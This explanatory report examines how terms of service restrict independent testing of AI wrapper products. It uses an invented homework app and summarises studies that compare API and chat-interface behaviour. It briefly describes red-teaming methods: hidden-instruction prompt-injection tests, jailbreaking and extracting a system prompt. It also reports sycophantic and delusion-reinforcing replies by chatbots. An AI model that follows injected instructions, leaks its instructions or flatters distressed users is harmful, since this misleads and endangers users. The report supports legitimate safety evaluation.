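# Terms of Service and Independent Testing of Applications Built on AI Models

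## What is an AI wrapper product, and who can test it?

An AI wrapper product is an application whose main function comes from an AI model that another company supplies. The seller of the application (the application company) writes instructions for the model, connects it to data, adds filters and builds an interface. The supplier (the model provider) usually gives access through an API, a programming interface that lets the application send text to the model and receive replies. Many homework tutors, companion chatbots and customer-service assistants work this way. The base model is the model as the provider sells it, already trained to chat and to refuse some requests. The application layer is everything the product adds between the base model and the user.

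To find out whether such a product gives a child dangerous advice, an outsider has to use it, which means accepting its terms of service, the standard contract between a company and its users. Those terms often forbid what testing requires. They usually incorporate a usage policy, which lists acceptable and unacceptable uses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms, and that the company can respond by closing the account or going to court.

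Many AI products are built on a few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some of the 30 belong to the model makers, so the sample is not limited to wrappers, but it suggests that published safety testing seldom covers the product people use.

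### The path of one message

Brackenby is an invented homework app for pupils aged 11 to 16. A small company makes it and rents the model from a large provider. A fourteen-year-old types, "can you just write my Macbeth essay, I'm so dead if I fail again."

The interface accepts the text and may trim it if it is too long. Brackenby's server then looks up the date of birth the pupil entered at sign-up and applies the settings for minors. An input filter, typically a small separate classifier, scores the message for danger and might give "so dead" a moderate self-harm score.

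Next the software gathers material for the model. Its memory, which stores notes on earlier sessions, supplies a line recording that this pupil failed a test last week and has been sleeping badly. Retrieval, a search through the company's documents, returns two pages of a study guide. The software also adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the pupil never sees. These tell the model to be patient, not to write assignments, and to offer a helpline number if a pupil mentions self-harm. The base model receives all of this as one long text, and the pupil's own sentence may be the smallest part.

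The model may produce an answer straight away or a request for a tool, such as a web search or a function that emails a parent. If it produces a request, Brackenby's server runs the tool and sends the result back to the model for another round. An output filter checks the finished reply and can replace it with a stock message. The interface then formats the reply or the stock message.

Real products order these steps differently, and many leave some out, while others have more. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divided the route through a chat product into nine stages. Few users would suspect some of these, such as the experimental group the company assigns an account to and the settings that control how much replies vary. The researchers could not observe two of the stages, the machinery that serves the model and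 the exact version of the model that answered.

Any of Brackenby's layers can fail while the base model works perfectly well.

| Layer | A possible failure | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The app cuts off the end of a long message, where the pupil mentions hurting herself | Paste messages of increasing length with the crucial sentence last, and see when replies stop reflecting it |
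| Account and age check | A pupil who enters a false birth year gets adult settings | Open accounts with different birth dates and compare what each can reach |
| Input filter | A plea for help in slang or in Polish passes unnoticed | Send the same plea in several spellings and languages |
| Memory | A note that the pupil deleted still shapes later replies | Plant a distinctive fact, delete it, start a new session and ask questions that would bring it out |
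| Retrieval | The search returns an outdated syllabus and the reply teaches from it | Ask about topics that changed recently, where the tester knows the right answer |
| System prompt | The rule against writing assignments gives way after twenty turns of pleading | Hold long conversations that keep up the pressure |
| Tools | Text hidden on a web page triggers an email to a parent | Put harmless hidden instructions on a page the tester owns, and ask the app to read it |
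| Output filter | The filter strips the helpline number out of a good reply | Send messages that call for the number, and check what reaches the screen |

A tester who has only an API key for the base model cannot run any of these tests on Brackenby. She could write a system prompt and hope that it resembles the real one, but Wang and colleagues found that such approximations did not reliably close the gap between the API and the product, even for the providers' own chat products. The provider does not undertake to cover the rest either. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes the developer responsible for safeguards on its own deployment and requires extra ones for products that let minors talk to the model directly, which may include age verification, filtering and monitoring.

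Testing the layers one at a time would also miss how they affect one another. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace mental-health chatbot whose user writes that he feels overwhelmed. The system adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the result as a crisis, and a passing remark leads to a formal report. Brackenby could similarly combine the Macbeth pupil's middling filter score with the note about her bad sleep and send her parents an alarming email. Perhaps they should receive it, but no single component has malfunctioned, so there is no obvious place to look for a problem. Neumann and Singh's earlier paper, *Caught in the Cascade*, noted that an audit of the model would show its general ability to recognise distress and an audit of the application would show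 the final intervention, but neither would show how the one led to the other.

How much this matters depends on the tester's goal. She only has to use Brackenby as a pupil would to show that it sends needless alarms. But to work out who should fix the problem, she needs to see inside the product, and usually nobody can see all of it. The provider, the application company and the user each control some components and have little view of the others. Even a plain refusal is hard to explain from outside because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a moderation filter, the model or the interface could have blocked the reply.

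### Whose permission a tester needs

Two contracts govern Brackenby, one between the provider and the application company and one between the application company and the pupil. A researcher who opens a Brackenby account accepts the second. If she also holds an API key to compare the app with the bare model, the provider's terms bind her as well. The chain of contracts is longer if the application company buys the model through a cloud reseller or rents its input filter from another firm.

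The model provider's rules are meant to apply to an application's users as well as to the company that builds it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers "the end users of products or services integrating Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's family of models). A pupil who has never heard of Anthropic may not have agreed to anything with it, and how far the policy could bind her directly is a legal question. Anthropic can act without settling that question. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the application company and its users may use the model only in line with the policy, and Anthropic may suspend all or part of the company's access if any user breaks it. The company must also defend Anthropic against outside claims that arise from such a breach.

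OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 is similar. The customer is responsible for everyone who uses the service through its application, and must not let those users bypass safety measures. If a user breaks the agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer is slow to act. A copy marked as approved on April 30, 2026 for sale to the US government keeps the clause on responsibility for users (OpenAI, 2026). An application company would naturally meet such a duty by writing the same prohibition into its own terms. A rule that a provider requires its customers to pass on is called a flow-down term.

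Suppose the provider invites a researcher to jailbreak its model, which means phrasing requests to get replies the model would normally refuse. The invitation gives her the provider's permission, but not that of Brackenby's maker. If the maker's terms forbid attempts to defeat safety features, that ban still applies, and the maker can close her Brackenby account the same day.

If Brackenby's maker invites her to attack the app, it can waive its own terms but not the provider's. Anthropic prohibits anyone from deliberately bypassing guardrails in its products, including by jailbreaking, without its prior authorization. An OpenAI customer that encouraged the attempt would break its promise not to permit it. Whether the maker's permission is enough depends on which parts of the app she tests. It probably is enough for testing the age gate with a false birth date or checking whether deletion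 empties the memory store, because these tests involve only parts the maker built. Trying to extract self-harm instructions involves the provider's model, so the provider's policy applies. Read literally, Anthropic's policy would require even Brackenby's own staff to get authorization before jailbreaking the model the app uses.

The researcher may not know whose authorization to seek. For high-risk advice in fields such as medicine and law, Anthropic's policy requires the business to tell the recipient that AI was involved, but the business doesn't have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model.

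Statutes may also restrict testing, even when a contract permits it. In the United States, two matter most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking law and allows both criminal prosecution and civil suits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

### Borderline cases

A provider's own chat product has an application layer with hidden instructions, memory and filters, but it is not a wrapper, because the same company is responsible for both the model and the application. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which govern the Claude.ai chatbot, are a contract directly between the user and Anthropic and include the usage policy. Anthropic alone can therefore grant or refuse any permission that a contract can give.

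Apps that run inside a chat product reverse the arrangement, because the outside firm supplies the tools and the host supplies the model and the conversation. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* allow an app to have its own end-user terms. A pupil who opened Brackenby from within ChatGPT could therefore be subject to both OpenAI's consumer terms and Brackenby's.

Companies that train or adapt models are harder to classify. One that trains its own model from scratch and sells a product on it is in the same position as Anthropic with Claude.ai. One that fine-tunes a rented model, training it further on its own examples, still depends on the provider and is bound by the provider's terms. In between are companies that download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own servers. Their upstream contract is a licence, and there may be no provider able to monitor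 the traffic or cut it off. An outside tester gains little from this. She can examine the public model closely, but Neumann and Singh observe that the system around an open model can remain a black box. Companies also switch models, or send some messages to a rented model and others to their own, so a tester has to check whether a product counts as a wrapper at the date of the test.

### Who does the testing

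Brackenby's maker can test its own app. Its staff can read the system prompt and the logs, which no outsider can, but they also choose the questions and decide what to publish. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten of companies' self-audits of their generative AI models and found that real-world uses in sectors such as education were notably absent. The audits concentrated on hostile users in hypothetical scenarios. Tests of that kind were not designed for ordinary users, such as a tired fourteen-year-old with an essay due.

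The maker could instead commission an audit. An outside firm has some distance from the maker and may get deep access, but the maker pays it and agrees the scope. Even an audit described as independent can be narrow and confidential. OpenAI's Services Agreement, for example, describes an independent auditor's examination of the company's security policies and controls, and a customer may request the report once a year, as confidential information. That report is useful to a business deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its data, but not to a parent.

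Independent evaluation, in the stricter sense, is testing by people whom the company does not pay or select and whose publications it does not control. Selection matters as much as payment, and Longpre and colleagues cite well-known conflicts of interest when a company picks its own auditor. A company can also control publication through a benchmark clause, a contract term that forbids users to publish performance tests of the product.

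Much of this work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. In computer security, the phrase traditionally meant an authorized group imitating an attacker. AI researchers use it more loosely, to cover testing with or without the company's consent.

Where consent exists, it usually takes one of two forms. In a researcher access program, a company gives approved applicants credits, accounts or permission to test, so the company chooses who tests. A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects anyone who tests in good faith and meets stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues divide this protection into a legal part, against lawsuits, and a technical part, against account suspension. Brackenby's tester would need both protections, and if only the model provider promised them, the app's maker could still sue her or block her access.

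## Does testing the base model show how the product behaves?

A researcher who tested only the base model would not have to accept Brackenby's terms. She would need an API key and the provider's permission, and she could send thousands of prompts in an afternoon. Most researchers work this way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of those studies, the researchers tested models mainly through APIs.

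Testing the base model can replace testing the product only if the two behave alike. In 2026 several teams checked this by sending the same prompts to a model's API and to its consumer website or app. They tested the providers' own chat products, such as ChatGPT, so any conclusion about wrappers is an inference from their results.

### Benchmark scores

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing seven systems between March and May 2026: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. Their prompts came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. Six measure general ability, and the team used a condensed version of these with 858 questions. The other three measure social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy.

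A comparison like this can easily go wrong because the website might draw on earlier questions or search the web, or the company might update the model between tests. The team therefore opened a new chat for every question, switched off memory and personalisation, and disabled tools. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so on both routes they told the model not to use it. They waited until every session was ready before sending each prompt, then sent it to all of them within seconds. They put every question through each route five times.

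Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse through the interface, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). They were also less consistent there. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 94.8% through the interface and 96.9% through the API.

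The table gives average scores for the seven systems, in percent. Higher is better on all nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Interface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
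| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual knowledge | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever tells the story | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 |

The route made little difference on science, arithmetic and academic questions but a considerable difference on sycophancy. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the average gap falls to a little over two points.

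AITA is named after the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers to judge it. Each test item pairs a post whose author the forum found blameless with the same quarrel rewritten from the other person's side. A model fails if it tells both people they are in the right. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API but only 44.2% through the website, so testing it only through the API would have overstated the website's performance on this test.

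GPT 5.4 Thinking accounts for about half of the gap on WinoGrande, the second largest in the table. It scored 94% through the API and 75% through the interface. Its agreement between runs dropped almost as much, so its performance through the interface seems to have been erratic, not just consistently worse.

Wang and colleagues also show that the performance difference between the API and the interface is similar in size to the difference between two model versions, which is useful for scale. But their results give little support to their suggestion that switching from the API to the interface can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. In their own comparison, made through the API, the newer of two ChatGPT models scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

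Collecting the interface answers was difficult and may have breached the providers' terms of service. The team wrote software that opened a browser, typed each prompt into the chat box and saved the page. The software typed the prompts because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. The team kept to 150 queries every three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid setting off bot detection. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that terms of service "may restrict browser automation, even for research purposes", and that others who repeat the audit may face legal or practical barriers. They published the software with guidance on rate limits and complying with the applicable terms.

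### Imitating the product through the API

If the product differs from the API because of its hidden instructions and settings, a tester could try to copy them. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using texts that people had circulated as the providers' system prompts. The copies brought the API's consistency close to the interface's, but the average gap in accuracy, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

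The sycophancy scores, which are the percentages of pairs that each system passed, show how the average could stay the same while individual results changed a lot.

| System | API alone | API with copied system prompt | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
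| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The imitation worked fairly well for GPT 5.4 Thinking, overshot for Gemini, and moved Claude Opus's score away from the interface's. A tester who had never measured the interface would not know which of these results she had. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the real ones matter. But Brackenby's tester would be no better off, and probably worse, since few people extract and publish the system prompt of a small homework app.

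The team also varied the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight randomness tests, and it did in only one of the eight reasoning tests. The team ran these tests only on BBQ and HellaSwag, so the same settings could still matter for sycophancy, where the gap was larger.

The providers do not disclose exactly which models their websites use, so the researchers matched each product to the nearest API model they could find. Part of the gap between the API and website results may therefore come from differences between the models. The researchers also used Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT, and a teenager with a free account might get different responses.

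### Flattery, delusion and distress

Klem and Peters studied sycophancy in more depth, using 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Besides the two-sided test, they measured whether replies validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's framing of a dispute. On the four measures combined, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases through the interface and 63.6% through the API. Claude (63.8% and 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% and 47.1%) were also more sycophantic through the interface.

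DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on the two-sided test, backing both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% through its website. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony might be part of the reason. This seems doubtful, because the same company supplies both routes and the explanation would have to apply to only one.

Their results also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues on what appears to be the same model. On the two-sided test, Klem and Peters found ChatGPT 5.3 24 points more sycophantic through the interface, while Wang and colleagues found it 3 points less sycophantic. Both teams took their quarrels from the same collection but used different samples, and Klem and Peters required a verdict with no explanation, which may have mattered. The gap that one team measures on one occasion is evidently not a fixed property of the product.

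Long conversations are harder to test, and Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did much of the work by hand in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 respond to a simulated user sliding into mania or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. In one scenario, the user begins by saying that they have slept for two hours and that lifts are stopping at the floors they think of. For the website half of the study, research assistants pasted in the messages one at a time, 560 turns in all. Two of them graded each reply for eight behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or suggesting outside help.

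ChatGPT-4o scored much worse through the API than on the website. Its score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 on the website, and its score for suggesting outside help was about 40 times higher on the website. ChatGPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was lower through the API (1.95) than on the website (2.26), but that difference is well within the margin of error. An API test would therefore have overstated how harmful ChatGPT-4o was on the website and been about right for ChatGPT-5.

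The sample is small and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), but the models are better matched than in most of these studies because OpenAI offered these API models as the ones running in ChatGPT. The most worrying result may have nothing to do with the interface. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for ChatGPT-5 with results that another project had collected in August under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one. By October, the ratio had reversed. If a company had built an app on that model and tested it in August, the app would have behaved differently two months later even if the company had changed nothing.

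*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested one scenario on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. In the scenario, a quarrel over a borrowed perfume has turned physical, and the speaker, who is crying and swearing, has fallen down the stairs and hit their head. Each system received the message 30 times in each of three ways: as speech through the API, as speech in its app and as text in its app.

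None of the 120 API replies included a question about whether the speaker was safe or hurt. In the apps, 22 of Claude's 30 replies to speech and 23 of its 30 replies to text included one. The counts were 8 and 28 for Gemini, 15 and 4 for GPT, and 4 and 0 for Grok. Every API reply and every app reply to text included advice to get medical care, but only 81 of the 120 people who spoke to the apps would have heard that advice, including only 10 of 30 with Grok. Someone testing through the API would therefore have expected fewer safety questions and more medical advice than app users received.

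This evidence is only suggestive. For Gemini, GPT and Grok, the API and the app ran different models. Claude Sonnet 5 ran in both, but Anthropic's API did not accept audio, so the researchers sent it a transcript with measurements of pitch and pauses. Eight of the 30 GPT replies through the API also hit a length limit and broke off, which matters because questions such as "are you somewhere safe?" tend to come at the end.

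Smaller pieces of evidence also point in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots validated a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini moderate sensitive statements differently through the API and on the web. According to Klem and Peters, the web interfaces were stricter. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API.

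### Shopping advice, and how much a product differs from itself

All of these comparisons need a baseline, because a chatbot seldom gives the same answer twice. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) illustrate this most clearly in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 requests for product recommendations that real people had typed to chatbots, and sent each one three times to the websites and the APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent the API request about a fifth of a second after the website answered.

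They then compared the web domains that each answer displayed as sources. They measured overlap as the number of domains on both lists divided by the number of distinct domains across the two lists. For example, two lists of three domains with one in common would overlap by 20%. The average overlap between website and API was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT comparisons, the two lists shared no domains.

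A large part of the disagreement between website and API in those figures is ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated a question on the same website, the overlap was only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. There are also systematic differences. For example, Gemini's API was 44 points more likely than its website to display YouTube, and ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia more often than its website did, while the website favored review sites.

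Matching the models was also difficult here because the ChatGPT website did not show logged-out visitors which model they were using. The researchers asked the chatbot, and it named the model they were using in the API, but they could not verify the answer. The comparison also covers only the sources displayed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not report whether the API and the website recommended the same phones.

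### The missing middle

Neumann and Singh argued in 2025 that some auditors examine the base model and others examine the finished application in its field, such as medicine or education, but too few examine the "missing middle" between the two: the memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and filters. Researchers do study these components, but mostly one at a time, for instance by testing whether a model obeys its system prompt or whether a jailbreak gets past a filter.

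Neumann and Singh think this is inadequate, partly because a small change in one layer can become a larger one in the next, as with Brackenby's needless alarm, and partly because some components take precedence over others. A provider's platform-level rule can override an application company's instruction, and the company may never find out.

Their position paper offers a hypothetical example and no measurements. The 2026 comparisons support the more modest of its two claims, that one cannot infer a product's behaviour from the model's. They do not show that small changes build up from layer to layer, because none of them isolates the layers and traces a message through them. Wang and colleagues switched off memory, personalisation and most tools before testing, so they measured their 3.4-point gap without much of what normally sits between the model and the user. An ordinary user's gap could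 be larger or smaller.

### From chat products to wrappers

Brackenby's maker builds on the API rather than ChatGPT, so the app does not include whatever OpenAI or another provider adds to its own website. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o often suggested outside help on the ChatGPT website but almost never did through the API. An app built on that API starts out with the same omission, which its maker has to notice and fix. Good results for a provider's chatbot are not evidence that the maker has done so.

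The same fact also helps the API tester, because a wrapper calls the same API she can. If she knew which model it used, she could avoid the guesswork about matching the API to the product that troubles all the studies of ChatGPT and Gemini. A thin wrapper, with a two-line system prompt and no memory, might behave almost exactly like the bare model, while one with retrieval, memory, filters and a persona might differ from it more than any chat product in these studies does. It is hard for an outsider to tell which kind of wrapper a product is without testing it.

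Direct evidence on third-party applications is scarce. The nearest case is a 2025 audit in which Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave worse service to speakers of some dialects. The three also compared Rufus with a replica built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, according to Kirgis and colleagues. If a replica behaves differently from the original, the cause may be an inaccurate copy, which is also a problem with copied system prompts.

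A cleaner experiment would need an application company's cooperation. The company would tell researchers which model it uses and let them send the same messages to the base model and to the finished app, with each layer switched on in turn.

For some purposes, none of this matters much. A school that wants to know whether Brackenby can do fractions will learn most of what it needs from the base model's mathematics scores, and a gap of one or two points should not concern the school.

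### The case for concentrating on base models

Someone worried mainly about catastrophes, such as AI helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, could accept all of this evidence and still test only base models. A system prompt about patience and *Macbeth* does not contain the knowledge needed to do either. If the base model lacks that knowledge, the apps built on it generally will too, so one thorough test covers all of them with one company's permission. If the base model has it, a careful tester would assume that somebody will get past any filters an app has added.

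The benchmark results give this view some support. In 42 comparisons, covering six tests of general ability on seven systems, the interface scored higher than the API only five times, and only one of those differences was statistically significant. An API score therefore looks like a reasonable upper limit on what the same model can do through a chat window, which is what someone worried about dangerous capabilities wants to know. Neumann and Singh themselves mention research suggesting that the core behaviour of larger models is harder to change, which would limit how much the layers above the model can alter it.

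However, the base model's results don't set a firm upper limit on what a product can do, because tools can give an application abilities that the model lacks. A model on its own cannot read a company's files or email a parent, and Wang and colleagues had disabled the products' tools. A tester can connect her own tools to the API, as a serious test of dangerous capabilities would, but she is then testing an application she built and can only guess how other applications behave. The benchmarks were also limited to exam questions and common-sense puzzles. None of these studies compared testing through the API with testing the product on weapons or hacking, so it is plausible but untested that their findings extend to the most serious risks.

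The argument is weakest for harms that require no rare ability. All the models that Lee and colleagues tested can produce the question "are you safe right now?", and each did so in its own app, but the same model families never did through the API. A pupil in trouble needs to know how the product will behave, and the API tests made ChatGPT-4o look worse than it was in its app and Claude Haiku look better. API results therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well the product will behave.

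Researchers could sensibly test base models for what the most malicious users could do with them, and products for how they affect the people who use them. Only the product tests require a researcher to open a Brackenby account.

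## Which contract terms restrict testing of AI applications?

Anyone who opens a Brackenby account accepts a long list of prohibitions, most of which are unrelated to research. Of those that affect testers, some forbid a test or the tools for running it, and others allow testing but forbid publishing the results. A company can close an account for violating any of these clauses, even if no court would enforce the clause and no prosecutor would pursue the violation.

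Together, two current contracts contain most of these clauses. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on June 8, covers the company's products, including the coding agent Devin. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on May 14, covers a service that generates images and video. Luma builds its own models and also offers other companies' AI tools, so it is only partly a wrapper company, but its list of restrictions is very thorough.

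### Attacking the product

One way to test Brackenby's tools is to hide harmless instructions on a web page and see whether the app follows them and emails a parent. That is a security test, and under Luma AI's terms, users may not "conduct any security or vulnerability test of the Services". The clause makes no exception for people who test only their own accounts or report flaws privately.

Some rule of this kind is reasonable. Careless probing can take a service down or expose another customer's files, and the company's engineers cannot tell whether the person doing it is a researcher or a thief. But a company could forbid only disruption, access to other people's data, and publication of a flaw before the company has had time to fix it. Anthropic's usage policy comes closer to this. It forbids using Anthropic's products to look for vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization,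 but it exempts research on systems the researcher owns or operates, and research within an authorized bug bounty program (in which a company pays for reported flaws) or a vulnerability disclosure policy. Brackenby's tester would benefit only if Brackenby's maker had such a program or policy, or agreed to the test. The rule could affect her even if Brackenby ran on another company's model, because it applies to anyone who uses Claude to help find the flaws.

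Bans on bypassing safeguards are harder to narrow. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorization. The community guidelines of Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, prohibit hacking, bypassing safety systems, and "attempts to manipulate the system, create rule-breaking content", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas captured the guidelines in May 2026 and has since withheld some of the clauses it had published, so their wording is less certain than that of Cognition's or Luma's terms.

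The company requires authorization for testing to prevent misuse. A jailbreak that works for a researcher works for anybody, and research and misuse look the same in the logs. A company could exempt testers who report what they find and keep dangerous output to themselves, but it can't check in advance that they will. Requiring authorization solves that problem, but it also lets the company choose its testers.

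Many useful tests don't bypass any safeguards. A researcher who writes to Brackenby as a frightened fourteen-year-old, for example, is using the app as its maker intended. She may still break a rule about content, because the usual way to find out whether an app will supply something harmful is to ask for it. Anthropic's prohibited uses include "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm. According to ConductAtlas' summary, Character.AI's guidelines forbid users to seek medical, legal, financial or tax advice on the platform. A researcher who asks a character whether two medicines are safe together breaks this rule, even if she only wants to see whether the answer is dangerous.

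Companies need rules like these to act against people who want the harmful material. They could add an exemption for questions asked to evaluate the product, but anyone caught asking could then claim to be evaluating it. The exemption would therefore need a condition, such as a written test plan that predates the questions.

### Insulting the model on purpose

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Testers sometimes have a good reason to be cruel to a model. For example, teenagers will insult a homework app, so a researcher might insult it for fifty turns to test whether it responds with insults.

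Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a ban on abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude on October 8. The company said the ban covers only extreme and repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Its stated scope excludes model testing and research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). A test that sends a model fifty insults should therefore be allowed.

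The protection has some gaps. Anthropic stated the research exemption in its explanation of the rule but not in the policy clause, whereas the exemption for security research is in the policy itself. The word "needless" in the clause may still protect some testing, since a test has a purpose. An application company that copied the clause into its own terms could easily omit the explanation. The exemption also doesn't affect the ban on jailbreaking, so a tester who uses repeated insults to get the model past a safeguard still needs authorization.

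The practical effect on testing is probably small. EconoTimes reports that on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the company's main response is to let Claude end the conversation. The user can then start another, though the interruption could still spoil a test of very long conversations.

### Looking inside the product

Cognition's customers may not "reverse engineer, disassemble, decompile, decode" the service or try to access "any software component" of it. Luma AI forbids attempts to reach its source code or non-public APIs, "except as required by Law".

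This wording suits conventional software, where the code is what someone might steal. In a wrapper, the valuable part may be the system prompt, which is written in ordinary English and which a user can sometimes obtain by asking the app to repeat its instructions. It is debatable whether a system prompt is a software component and whether asking for it is reverse engineering, but a cautious researcher would assume that the company will answer yes to both.

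Confidentiality clauses add to the risk. Cognition's clause covers information about its products that the recipient "would reasonably deem to be confidential, whether or not marked". The duty lasts five years after the agreement ends, and longer for trade secrets. The clause excludes information that was already public through no fault of the recipient, so a researcher could probably discuss a prompt that someone else had leaked, but perhaps not one she had extracted herself.

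A small application company has a strong interest in keeping its prompt secret. Brackenby's maker rents its model, so a rival with its prompt and study guides would have much of the product. The prompt may also contain the exact wording of the safety rules, which would help people evade them. A narrower clause could forbid anyone to reuse the prompt or publish it whole, but allow a tester to check whether it leaks and to quote an instruction that causes harm. Many tests do not require the prompt at all.

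### Scripts and invented pupils

Luma AI forbids using its service "through the use of any engine, software, tool, agent, device, or mechanism". Read literally, this includes a web browser, though the examples that follow (spiders, robots, crawlers and data mining tools) make the intention clearer. Anthropic's consumer terms of February 2024, since replaced, defined the restriction more clearly, forbidding access "through automated or non-human means" except with an API key or explicit permission.

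A ban on automation matters most when the failure is rare. Suppose Brackenby mishandles one distressed message in 200. The tester needs about 600 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, since the chance of seeing none is 0.995 to the power 600, or about 5%. If each try takes five minutes by hand, that is 50 hours of work. She would need far more to show that the failure happens more often in Polish than in English.

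The company's main concern is probably cost. A wrapper company typically pays the model provider for the amount of text sent and received, while the user may pay a flat subscription or nothing, so a script left running overnight can be expensive. Scripts can also overload the service or copy its contents. A limit on volume would prevent most of these problems. At Wang and colleagues' rate of 150 queries every three hours, Brackenby's tester could send 600 single messages in twelve hours.

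Identity rules can also restrict testing, because testing an age check requires entering a false birth date. Luma AI requires "accurate, complete, and up-to-date information" at registration and forbids users to claim a false identity. It excludes children under 13 and requires a parent's consent for those between 13 and 18. Character.AI gives users under 18 a separate model and a smaller choice of characters, according to ConductAtlas. To test how that model treats a 15-year-old, an adult has to pose as one or recruit one, and recruiting one exposes a child to replies that may be harmful.

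Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send inputs that would break its policy anyway. Opening two accounts only to compare settings would not obviously break this rule, although the policy separately forbids circumventing the sign-up process.

Companies have good reason to object to adults who pose as children, especially on platforms where users can contact one another. False ages also corrupt the records companies need to comply with child privacy law. These reasons are weaker for an app like Brackenby, where a pupil talks only to the software. Its maker could allow invented accounts that contact no real person and are deleted by the tester afterwards. It would be safer for the company if testers registered these accounts with it first, but the company would then know which replies a researcher was grading.

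### Using and publishing the results

Some terms also restrict what testers may do with the outputs they collect. Cognition's agreement bars them from using outputs to develop a competing product or to train an AI model without written approval. Luma AI forbids using its output to "create, test, train, or otherwise develop" any AI model. The ban on testing oddly covers a researcher who runs Luma's videos through another company's deepfake detector to see whether it catches them, because the detector is an AI model.

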